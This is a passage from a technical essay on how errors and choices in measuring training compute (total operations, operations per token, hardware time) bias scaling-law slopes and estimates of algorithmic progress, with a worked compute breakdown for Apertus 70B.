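Second, some guesses don't flatten the line. Suppose a researcher knows the hardware burden of every model exactly and assumes 40% utilisation throughout, while true utilisation varies from 20% to 60% for reasons unrelated to the size of the run. The estimates leave out this variation, so they vary less than the true values, and the fitted slope is right on average. Statisticians call this Berkson error. The attenuation formula applies to noise added to the true values, such as a rumour that gives the wrong number of processors. Database entries contain both kinds of error, so the real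 flattening is probably between zero and the amounts in the table.

Detailed reports can also be more accurate than the narrowest band. OpenAI compared operation counts with processor time in five cases. When the two figures that didn't follow from their inputs are corrected, the log10 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.11. Even if all of that variation were noise in one method, the reliability would be about 0.99 in a sample with a standard deviation of 1.

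### Running the regression the other way

A researcher can instead regress log(compute) on log(1/error rate), so that the slope is the implied degree. The noise in compute is then in the outcome, where it doesn't bias the slope. But models with the same compute also differ in performance because of their data, their design and luck on the test. That variation is now in the predictor, where it flattens the line and makes the estimated degree too low.

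The usual regression gives a degree that is too high and the reverse regression gives one that is too low, so the true degree lies between them if two conditions hold:

- The noise in compute is unrelated to true compute and to performance.
- The other influences on performance are unrelated to compute.

The reverse regression's degree equals the ordinary degree multiplied by R², so calculating it requires no new data. For total operations in the 2022 version of the ImageNet study, Thompson and colleagues reported a degree of 12.1 and an R² of 0.71, which gives a reverse degree of 8.6. Halving the error rate would then take between about 390 and 4,400 times the compute. The lower figure is right if all the scatter around the line comes from noise in compute, and the upper one if none of it does. In the 2020 version, the R² for operations per pass was only 0.43, and the degree ranges from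 3.9 to 9.

R² also limits how noisy the compute figures can be. McGill University's *Effect of Errors in X and Y on measured correlation and slope* shows that noise in either variable weakens the correlation, so apart from sampling error, R² can't exceed the reliability of the compute data. If the noise is the kind that flattens the fitted line, an R² of 0.71 therefore implies a reliability of at least 0.71.

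The second condition often fails. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that developers decide how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If larger training runs tend to use better algorithms, both regressions attribute some of the algorithms' benefit to compute, and the true degree can be higher than either estimate. Ho and colleagues expect this bias when they fit a line through every model with a compute estimate, rather than through models trained by the same recipe. They still report the wider fit as a check because it uses many more models.

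### Errors that all point the same way

If every compute figure is twice the true value, the intercept of the line changes but the slope doesn't. The error therefore doesn't affect estimates of how many times more compute an improvement takes, but at 4.5-fold annual growth it brings forward the predicted date when developers will reach 10²⁶ operations by about five and a half months.

An error that changes over the years does affect the slope. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold per year for five years, while true utilisation falls from 40% to 20% and the researcher assumes 40% throughout. Compute grows about 1,800-fold but seems to grow 3,700-fold, so a degree of 12 appears as 13.1. A change in number format can have the opposite effect. If developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and the researcher keeps using the 16-bit rating, the latest estimates could be half the true values, and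 the degree would appear as 10.9.

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations revealed a shared error of this kind. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this ceiling is far below what outsiders had assumed. In a reply to backslashN, a commenter named Vladimir Nesov used the news to revise a guess for the Opus 4.x models from 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter to 450 billion and 60. By the rule of six, this lowers the total from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Nesov now also suspects that Anthropic trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic, and that utilisation was lower than the 60–70% in the earlier calculations.

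If a researcher overestimates the compute of every closed model because of the same wrong assumptions, adding more closed models won't average out the error. Most of these models are also at the top of the compute range. If the true range is a factor of 1,000 and the researcher overestimates the top end fourfold, a line drawn between the two ends gives a degree of 14.4 instead of 12.

Anthropic gave an upper limit of 10²⁶ for these models and, according to backslashN, added that many of them took considerably less. Plotting each one at 10²⁶ would therefore be another overestimate. Researchers can use the limit without inventing exact values if their regression accepts upper limits.

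### Which models have compute figures

If disclosure depends only on how much compute developers used, the missing models don't bias the slope, although their absence may narrow the range of compute and make any noise more harmful. Selection by performance is worse. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts Epoch AI's list, which includes a model if it set a new performance record, attracted many citations or more than a million users a month, has historical importance, or cost over a million dollars to train. An expensive model can qualify on cost alone, whereas a cheap one usually needs unusually good results or a lot of attention.

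Suppose the true degree is 12 and the average error rate is 20% at 10²⁰ operations and 9.3% at 10²⁴. If the list includes only the better small models, whose error rates average 16%, a line fitted to the listed models gives a degree of about 17.

Papers that report operations may describe different kinds of model from those that report hardware. A team with an efficient new design has a reason to publish its operation count, while a company with a large cluster may mention only the processors and the number of days. If so, differences between separate regressions on the two groups reflect the kind of model as well as the measure. Only 11 of the ImageNet models in the 2022 study had enough information for both measures.

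Leading developers now disclose little about either measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies from 0 to 100 on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the most opaque topics. Some of the fall may come from new scoring criteria and newly added companies, but disclosure also clearly declined in some cases. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed a training total of 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 and no figure in 2025.

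According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most compute-intensive models. The report still describes a clear rise in training compute, on the grounds that outsiders can estimate it independently. But it says a comparison between American and Chinese models "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years, because the American developers haven't reported their compute.

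Research papers, by contrast, seem to report compute more often than they used to. In *Position*, a poster on carbon reporting, Chiu found some information about compute in 57.3% of 1,000 papers from the 2025 ICML conference. The comparable figure for the 2019 NeurIPS conference was 17 out of 100 papers, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a study by Henderson and colleagues. The conferences differ, and "some information" may mean only the type of processor. Still, compute data seem to be getting better for ordinary research models and worse for frontier models, so a study limited to well-documented models represents the frontier less and less.

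### Correcting the slope

If the researcher knows the reliability, the simplest correction is to divide the slope by it, or equivalently to multiply the degree by it. The true variance isn't directly observable, but the recorded variance includes the noise, so

**reliability = 1 − error variance / variance of recorded log compute.**

With "Likely" estimates and a recorded standard deviation of 1.2, the reliability is 0.74, and an apparent degree of 16 becomes 11.9. If the recorded standard deviation is 0.7, the reliability is only 0.25. The correction then quadruples the slope, and a small error in the width of the band changes the result greatly.

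*Measured or Real?* (2026), which studies correlations between measurements of trained models, recommends correcting for measurement error only when the reliability is clearly above zero. It then divides by the upper confidence bound of the reliability, which makes the correction smaller. It also recommends reporting when a correction was declined. The same caution makes sense for compute measurements.

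Some researchers account for uncertainty by drawing random values from each model's band and refitting the line many times, but this adds the noise a second time. With "Likely" estimates, a true degree of 12 already appears as 16.4, and the refitted lines would centre on about 20.9. The average degree rises linearly with the added variance, so researchers can recover 12 by extending the trend back to zero total noise. This method, called simulation extrapolation, still depends on the bands being right.

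### Weighting and dropping uncertain models

The researcher can also rely less on the worst estimates. The next table uses an invented sample with equal numbers of Confident, Likely and Speculative models and a true degree of 12. True log10 compute has a standard deviation of 1 in every row but the last.

| Treatment | Reliability | Apparent degree |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all models, equal weights | 0.70 | 17.1 |
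| Weight by 1 / error variance | 0.84 | 14.3 |
| Drop Speculative models | 0.82 | 14.7 |
| Drop Speculative models, range narrows to a standard deviation of 0.7 | 0.68 | 17.6 |

The last row matters because many Speculative entries are closed models with very large training runs. Excluding them narrows the range of compute, so the remaining noise can flatten the line as much as before. Weighting has a similar drawback, since the Confident models get three-quarters of the total weight in this example.

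Epoch AI also records whether each figure came from the developer or was estimated from operation counts, hardware, cost, or benchmark scores. Studies of performance should exclude values inferred from benchmark scores, because using them to explain performance would be circular.

### Using a second measure

A second estimate of the same models' compute can remove the bias without anyone having to know the size of the noise. Suppose a researcher has both an operation count and a separate hardware estimate. The corrected slope is

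**covariance of log(error rate) and log(hardware estimate) / covariance of log(operation count) and log(hardware estimate).**

If the two estimates have unrelated errors, the noise drops out of both covariances on average. The hardware estimate is then called an instrument. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) applied an instrumental-variable correction to an earlier study of gendered language in speeches, which used a noisy computer-generated measure. For most outcomes, the estimated effect grew by 50–100%, as it would if the measure's reliability were between one-half and two-thirds.

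The two estimates often aren't independent. A developer may calculate its utilisation from an operation count, as Reflection did for Beam, so an estimate that uses this utilisation has the same errors as the count. The converted hardware values in the ImageNet study would be useless as instruments because they are exact functions of the operation counts, so the formula would return the ordinary slope. A second compute estimate also doesn't solve the problem that larger runs tend to use better algorithms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* recommends addressing that problem with experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or with an instrument that changes developers' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

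To find out how much the choice of measure matters, a researcher can fit both regressions to only the models that have both measures. A difference between the two degrees then can't be due to a difference in samples. But using fewer models makes the estimates less precise. With 11 models and an R² of 0.7, the 95% interval around a degree of 12 runs from about 8 to 24. The difference between the two degrees is often less uncertain than either degree, because an unusually good or bad model affects both lines in much the same way. However, models with both measures come from unusually open developers, and the difference may not be the same for other models.

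## How the measure affects estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It is hard to isolate in published models because developers usually improve their methods and use more compute at the same time. Researchers therefore estimate how much of the improvement comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms, though the rest often includes gains from better data. If the chosen measure misses some of the growth in compute, researchers also attribute the gains from that growth to algorithms.

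### Converting capability into compute

Ho and colleagues relate their capability scores to training compute with a straight line:

**capability = k × ln(total training operations) + b**

The slope k is the capability a model gains when compute increases 2.72-fold (one natural-log unit). The intercept b represents the quality of the algorithms. If two models used the same compute, the one with the higher score has the higher b.

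Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. A developer who wants only last year's capability can then reduce ln(compute) by Δb/k, so each year algorithms are worth

**e^(Δb/k) times as much compute.**

One alternative estimate in the paper has k = 0.22 and Δb = 0.27. These rounded values give a multiplier of 3.4, while Ho and colleagues report 3.5. At the reported rate, a model that took 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would take 10²⁵ a year later.

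A modest error in k changes the multiplier a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. With Δb still at 0.27, lowering k from 0.22 to 0.17 raises the multiplier from 3.4 to 4.9.

### Why the main estimate is sixfold

Ho and colleagues' main estimate has k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, which gives about sixfold progress per year. They estimated k differently and followed a different set of models over time.

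For the main estimate, they measured k within three families of Meta's language models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). The four models in each family share their data and methods, so differences in capability should come from compute. For the alternative estimate, they fitted one line through every model with a compute estimate. They acknowledge that this attributes some of the benefit of better algorithms to compute, which makes k too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low.

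The sixfold estimate tracks b among the models that were most capable at release. The 3.5-fold estimate tracks the models with the highest b, whether or not they were the most capable. The two groups differ because a developer can lead on capability with mediocre algorithms and a very large budget. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating a fivefold gain per month from that pair alone would give 5¹², or about 240-million-fold, progress per year.

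| Models followed over time | k from three families | k from all models |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable at release | 6× (1–50) | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) |
| Best algorithms | 9× (3–40) | 3.5× (2.6–4.8) |

In both rows, estimating k from all models cuts the multiplier by more than half. The ranges in the last column are narrower because that method uses many more models, but they don't account for the bias in k. The ranges in the middle column are wide largely because the families give different values of k. For the most capable models, the k from LLaMA 2 gives fourfold progress and the k from LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

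Another way to estimate progress is to compare models directly, looking for later ones that reached similar capability with less compute. These comparisons gave annual reductions in compute from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. A regression on compute and release date together gave about twentyfold, but the two rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Sixfold is a reasonable central estimate, though too uncertain to rely on heavily.

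### The same progress in operations per token

Suppose a researcher has data only on operations per token, and these grow as the square root of total operations. By the conversion rule for slopes, k doubles from 0.22 to 0.44. Capability at fixed compute still rises by 0.27 a year, so the multiplier is e^(0.27/0.44), or about 1.9, which is the square root of 3.5.

The same progress gives a multiplier of 1.9 for computation per update and 3.5 for total training operations. A developer can match last year's model with a network 1.9 times smaller, trained on 1.9 times fewer tokens, which reduces total operations 3.5-fold. A reader who compares a study reporting 1.9 with one reporting 3.5 might wrongly conclude that progress has sped up.

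The share of progress credited to algorithms is the same under either measure. If total operations grow 4.5-fold per year, compute adds 0.22 × ln(4.5), or 0.33 capability units a year. Algorithms add 0.27, which is 45% of the gain. Measured in operations per token, compute grows only 2.1-fold per year, but each log unit adds twice as much capability, so compute still adds 0.33 units.

Operations per token give a misleading estimate of algorithmic progress if developers change how long they train a network of a given size. Among open-weight models, tokens per active parameter have grown about 3.1-fold per year. At that rate, with total operations fixed, the network shrinks by a factor of √3.1, or 1.76, each year. A study that counts operations per token would find a smaller network with the same performance and attribute the reduction to better algorithms, although it came from longer training.

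| Measure | Annual multiplier | Share credited to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 3.5× | 45% |
| Operations per token, constant tokens per parameter | 1.9× | 45% |
| Operations per token, tokens per parameter growing 3.1-fold | 3.3× | 86% |

The calculation assumes that all models from the same year have the same number of tokens per parameter. The last multiplier is close to the first only by coincidence, because 1.9 × 1.76 is about 3.3. The share nearly doubles, so it is a better warning sign.

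### What earlier studies counted

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI didn't need to estimate k for their 2020 study, because they held performance fixed. They counted the total operations needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019 that number had fallen 44-fold.

The most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's comparison, EfficientNet-B0, takes about 0.39 billion multiply-adds per forward pass, while AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion. The smaller number of operations per pass explains only a factor of 1.9, and the remaining factor of 23 comes from needing fewer training examples to reach the target. If they had counted operations per pass, they would have missed almost all of the progress.

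In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a scaling law for ImageNet that allowed compute and data to become more effective over time. They estimated that better algorithms halved the required compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to their own ImageNet regression and found that three years of algorithmic progress were worth about a tenfold increase in compute.

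For language models, the standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and others. They modelled the effects of network size and training data separately and combined them into a figure for compute. They estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

| Study | What it measured | Published result | Equivalent per year |
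|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Reaching AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | Halving every 9 months | 2.5× |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet error | 10× in three years | 2.2× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on many benchmarks, from 2023 | 6× per year | 6× |

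All of these figures are based on compute for the whole training run, so confusing compute per pass with total compute doesn't explain the higher rate in the last row. The difference may be partly due to how performance was measured. Benchmark scores reflect everything developers do after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, whereas the 2024 study measured only how well models predict text.

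The 22,000-fold figure is also disputed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) says that correcting it for selection bias might reduce it about tenfold. Over 11 years, that would lower the annual rate only from 2.5-fold to 2.0-fold. Ho and colleagues expected a bias in the opposite direction when they pooled their models in 2025, so a correction may not always lower the estimate.

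### Gains that grow with compute

A single annual multiplier implies that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues defined the gain as a function of compute. If the old algorithm uses C operations and the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C), the gain is f(C).

One study changed a small Transformer one component at a time, such as the activation function or the optimizer. Most changes gave less than a twofold improvement. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from an LSTM (an older recurrent design) to a Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement. The measured improvement was only 7.9-fold because the benefits overlap.

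Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gave a factor of 77. But the advantage of a modern Transformer over one with 2017-style components hardly changed with scale.

The other gain that depended on scale came from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's for dividing compute between network size and data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this gain at 3.7-fold for 2023 budgets, and the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers at 352-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total the researchers could account for.

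Chinchilla's rule is to train smaller networks on more text. This change would look like a bigger advance measured in operations per token than in total training operations, because operations per token don't account for the extra text.

The figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues left out better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) and better data selection because the published estimates were too uncertain. Those estimates are 1.68-fold for tokenizers and at most threefold for data selection, so together they could explain up to a factor of five of the 6.5-fold gap. Dividing the 22,000 by ten to correct for selection bias would remove the gap.

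The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating the fitted lines across many orders of magnitude. The finding that some gains grow with compute is much better supported than the exact figure of 88%.

If gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical example, a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as C^0.2 and training budgets grow 4.1-fold per year. Even if nobody invents anything, algorithms then seem to improve 1.3-fold per year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the first Transformer. The formula e^(Δb/k) can't represent this, because it uses one k for every algorithm. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem but didn't have enough data to test it.

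How much this distorts an estimate depends on how far apart the compared models are in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether better algorithms could drive runaway AI progress without more hardware. In his made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A comparison across that range would include a large effect of scale. But Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold per year, the reduction factor in his example would grow only about 4% in three months. The next comparison would start from a model that already had the new design.

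### Estimates that contain their own answer

Researchers sometimes infer a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores. Suppose they do this with last year's line:

**ln(inferred compute) = (capability − last year's b) / k**

If a researcher uses the inferred compute figure in a study of algorithmic progress, the equation returns last year's b, so the study finds no progress for that model, however good its algorithms are. With k = 0.168 and frontier capability rising by 0.55 units a year, inferred compute would grow 26-fold per year. Ho and colleagues' main estimate attributes about sixfold of that growth to algorithms, which leaves 4.5-fold for compute. If the researcher instead assumes sixfold progress when inferring the compute, the study will find sixfold progress.

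"Effective compute" causes a similar problem. It is the number of operations that a chosen reference algorithm would have needed to match a model:

**effective compute = actual operations × e^((b − reference b)/k)**

Effective compute can be useful in a forecast because it combines growth in training operations and algorithmic progress in one number. But a regression of capability on effective compute already includes the gains from better algorithms, so a forecaster who adds an algorithmic multiplier counts them twice. If operations grow 4.5-fold per year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 27-fold per year, and multiplying by six again gives about 160-fold.

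In backslashN's LessWrong thread about Anthropic's training compute, Vladimir Nesov correctly distinguishes actual operations from effective compute. Nesov guesses that the model Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that new methods in 2026 gave about three times the effective compute. A developer using those methods could then match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ actual operations. Recording 3 × 10²⁶ for the newer model would hide the improvement.

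The conversion also depends on the reference algorithm and on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that a Transformer's effective compute, measured against an LSTM, grows faster than its actual operation count. A study that uses effective compute therefore needs to state its reference algorithm and the scale.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Kaplan said in a post on 4 December that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly said that day that much of the recent gain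 in capability had come from better algorithms rather than only from more compute.

The totals include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, so they aren't low merely because Anthropic left out a stage. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶.

For a model below the limit, the disclosure raises the estimate of b. Suppose an outsider had assumed 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The true total is at most a third of that, so b is at least 0.168 × ln(3), or 0.18 units, higher than the outsider thought. At Ho and colleagues' main rate, that difference equals more than seven months of algorithmic progress.

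That corrects the estimated level of Anthropic's algorithms in 2026, but calculating a rate of progress also requires an accurate figure for an earlier model. Distillation could complicate the comparison too. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, and if the compute total for Opus 4.8 excludes the training of Mythos 5, some of Opus 4.8's apparent efficiency comes from that uncounted compute.

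Kaplan's post also shows how much the performance measure matters. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A study based on loss would therefore find almost no progress between them, while one based on capability would find some. If the capability study counted only pretraining operations, it would wrongly attribute the gains from extra reinforcement learning compute to better algorithms.

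At OpenAI, loss and capability have diverged in the opposite way since the start of 2026. The evaluator METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since then than it did from 2022 to 2025, but the rise in capability scores hasn't sped up to match. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

McCandlish applied these estimates to regulation. Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point in California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, IT之家 reports. At 3.5-fold annual progress, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 22 months, and at sixfold progress, in about 15 months. The 1.9-fold rate is for operations per token, so it doesn't apply to a threshold on total operations. A regulator who used it would wrongly expect the same drop to take nearly four years.

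### When wrong compute figures change the rate

If public estimates of Claude's compute were too high, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose a researcher takes k from models with accurate compute figures, such as the LLaMA families. Overestimating a newer model's compute by a factor of r lowers its apparent b by k × ln(r). If r is the same every year, b is too low by the same amount every year, and Δb doesn't change. In general,

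**apparent annual multiplier = true annual multiplier / annual growth factor of r**

The table applies this to a true rate of sixfold per year.

| Error in the compute figures | Apparent progress per year |
|---|---|
| Every model four times too high | 6× |
| Accurate in one year, four times too high in the next | 1.5× |
| Overestimate grows steadily from none to fourfold over two years | 3× |
| Omitted reinforcement learning grows from nothing to half the total in one year | 12× |

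The last row underestimates compute, so it makes algorithms look better than they are. A study could overestimate the pretraining compute of closed models and also leave out their reinforcement learning. These errors might partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

The effect is different if the researcher estimates k from the same faulty figures. Suppose the overestimate grows with the size of the run instead of the year, reaching fourfold at the top of a 1,000-fold range. This error, which made a degree of 12 appear as 14.4, also lowers k by a factor of 1.2. A true sixfold gain then appears as 6^1.2, or 8.6-fold. Random errors in the compute figures also tend to inflate the estimate of progress, because they flatten the fitted line (attenuation) and so lower k.

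Closed frontier models are usually recent and large, so overestimating their compute can have both effects at once. A researcher can separate the effects by taking k from a model family with published compute figures, then checking whether the overestimates for other models have grown over time.

Ho and colleagues published their estimate in December 2025, before Anthropic released any of the models that Kaplan described. Errors about those models therefore can't have affected their sixfold rate, though similar errors about earlier models could have. If outsiders' overestimates had grown by 20% a year since 2023, the true rate would be about sevenfold. Extending the series into 2026 with the old guesses for Claude could introduce a much larger error, because the overestimate might jump in the final year.

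## Choosing a measure for a given question and reporting it

It is tempting to begin a study with whatever compute figures the papers happen to give. A researcher who begins with the question can work in this order:

1. State the question.
2. Choose the measure that answers it.
3. Decide which training to include and which counting conventions to use.
4. Calculate the measure for every model.
5. Calculate a second measure for as many of the models as possible.
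6. Repeat the estimate with each measure, using only the models that have both.
7. Report both results.

### Which measure fits which question

| Question | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How does capability respond to more training? | Total training operations | Developers can enlarge a model or train it for longer, and the total includes both |
| What does a run cost, and who can afford it? | Hardware time or dollars | Someone pays for the processors even when they are idle |
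| Which architecture is more efficient? | Operations per pass, at the same input size and training schedule | The count depends only on the network's design and its input |
| What does a finished model cost to run? | Operations per pass times the number of tokens processed | The length of training makes no difference once the model is finished |
| How fast could a run finish? | Number of updates and operations per update | Updates happen one after another, while processors can share the work within each |

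Most studies of progress ask the first question, so total operations should be their default. Researchers can often estimate this total even when developers don't report it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases of open-weight and open-source language models. Only two met their criterion for reporting the compute of the final training run, but 37 met their criterion for reporting the amount of training data. Anyone can count the parameters of a model with downloadable weights, so researchers can use the rule of six to estimate total operations for most of these releases.

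Hardware time is the right measure for cost because it is proportional to the bill when a developer rents the machines, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out. They also call comparisons of training time across papers "dubious at best", since the time depends on the exact hardware and software. To show who can afford the research, the hours should cover the whole project. *IADR* (2026), which trains networks to simulate moving surfaces, lists runs that add up to 284 GPU-hours. The whole project took more than 2,900, including architecture searches, tuning and failed runs.

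Operations per pass are most useful in a controlled comparison of designs. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on a Swiss family of open language models, describes a test of a new activation function, the nonlinear step inside a network's fully connected layers. The old function needs three weight matrices per layer and the new one needs two, so the researchers made the layers with the new function 50% wider to keep the number of operations the same. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.037 to 1.997 with the new function, and extra arithmetic can't explain the gain.

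Comparing designs by operation count doesn't establish which runs faster. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the total size of each calculation's inputs and outputs ranked versions of ResNet-50 by speed better than operation counts did, but they still recommend measuring the time directly.

Operations per pass can also be a reasonable measure when nobody has reported how long training lasted. *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) estimates total training operations for earlier models that generate microscope images. The developers of one model gave no training time, number of updates or batch size, so the paper assumes that only the model changed between experiments. Under that assumption, the ratio of two models' operations per pass equals the ratio of their totals, which puts this model's total at about 5% of a related model's 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.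 The assumption is reasonable for models from one research group or for classifiers trained on one standard dataset, but it is badly wrong for language models released in different years because developers have lengthened training so much.

### Fixing the scope and the conventions

Which training operations to count depends on which version of the model was tested. Apertus 70B, released in September 2025, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that starts from those weights and is pretrained on another 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, the additional pretraining took about 8.5 × 10²³ operations, while all of the successor's pretraining, including the original run, took about 7.2 × 10²⁴. A study of how capability responds to training needs the larger figure.

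Discarded training usually matters less. During the pretraining of Apertus 8B, the developers switched to 8-bit arithmetic, which made training 26% faster. After about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the 15 trillion training tokens, the loss rose sharply and they went back to the earlier weights. The discarded tokens belong in a cost estimate, but the finished model learned nothing from them.

A researcher also needs a rule for conflicting sources. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which compares models trained on brain scans, offers a sensible one. The study uses the developers' running count of operations if they published one, and otherwise calculates the total from the number of updates. Data saved with the model takes precedence over configuration files, code and the text of the paper.

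### Apertus 70B in every measure

Hernández-Cano and colleagues published enough detail to calculate every measure for Apertus 70B. The model is an ordinary dense Transformer with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Its pretraining sequences were 4,096 tokens long. The developers trained it on GH200 chips, which NVIDIA rates at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

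| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 80 × 8.56 × 10⁸, plus two vocabulary tables of 1.07 × 10⁹ | 7.06 × 10¹⁰ |
| Operations per pass, one token | 2 × 6.95 × 10¹⁰, plus 1.07 × 10¹⁰ for attention | 1.498 × 10¹¹ |
| Operations per update, first 4.4 trillion tokens | per-pass × 3 × 8.4 million tokens | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations per update, last 10.6 trillion tokens | per-pass × 3 × 16.8 million tokens | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ |
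| Number of updates | 525,000 + 632,000 | 1.16 million |
| Total training operations | per-pass × 3 × 15 trillion tokens | 6.74 × 10²⁴ |
| GPU-hours | reported by the developers | about 6 million |
| Hardware burden | 6 million × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Implied utilisation | total operations / hardware burden | 32% |

The total matches the developers' figure of 6.74 × 10²⁴. The rule of six gives 6.4 × 10²⁴, about 6% less, mainly because it leaves out attention, which the developers count in full. Halving the attention term, as Kaplan and colleagues do, gives 6.5 × 10²⁴. Differences this small hardly matter as long as the researcher uses the same formula for every model.

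Operations per update have no single value for this run, even though the network stayed the same, because they doubled when the developers doubled the batch size partway through. Hernández-Cano and colleagues round the number of updates to 1.1 million. Multiplying that by the final batch size gives 18.5 trillion tokens, 23% above the actual total, and multiplying it by the initial batch size gives 9.2 trillion, 38% below it.

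Two GPU-hour figures are defensible for this run. The published figure of 6 million excludes failures, downtime, model loading and the slow early period. At the measured speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours, so the published figure is close to the time the chips spent on useful training. The developers estimate that, with overheads, the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, which lowers the implied utilisation to 21%. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $12 million by the first figure and almost $18 million by the second, which is the better basis for budgeting a similar run.

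*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the actual run lasted roughly three months and used over 6 million GPU-hours. This is consistent with the 90-day calculation because the developers used only about half of the 4,096 GPUs for the first 4.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying the largest number of GPUs by the length of the run therefore overstates the hardware time.

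The energy figure has a different scope again. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 5 GWh, assuming all 4,096 chips drew 560 watts each for 90 days. Dividing 5 GWh by the 6 million GPU-hours gives 833 watts per chip, well above the 660-watt limit the developers had set. At 560 watts per chip, 6 million GPU-hours would use about 3.4 GWh.

An outsider could have estimated the total from the hardware, but the accuracy would have depended on the inputs. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% utilisation for large language models. Applying that to the 6 million GPU-hours gives 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, within 5% of the count. Using 4,096 chips for 90 days and a guessed utilisation of 40% gives 1.3 × 10²⁵, nearly twice the count and above the AI Act's threshold.

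Estimating hours from operations is no safer. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing by a realistic utilisation, and gives as an example the 38–43% that Llama 3.1's developers reported. For Apertus 70B, the estimate from that range is 4.4 to 5.0 million GPU-hours, but the true figure is at least 6 million.

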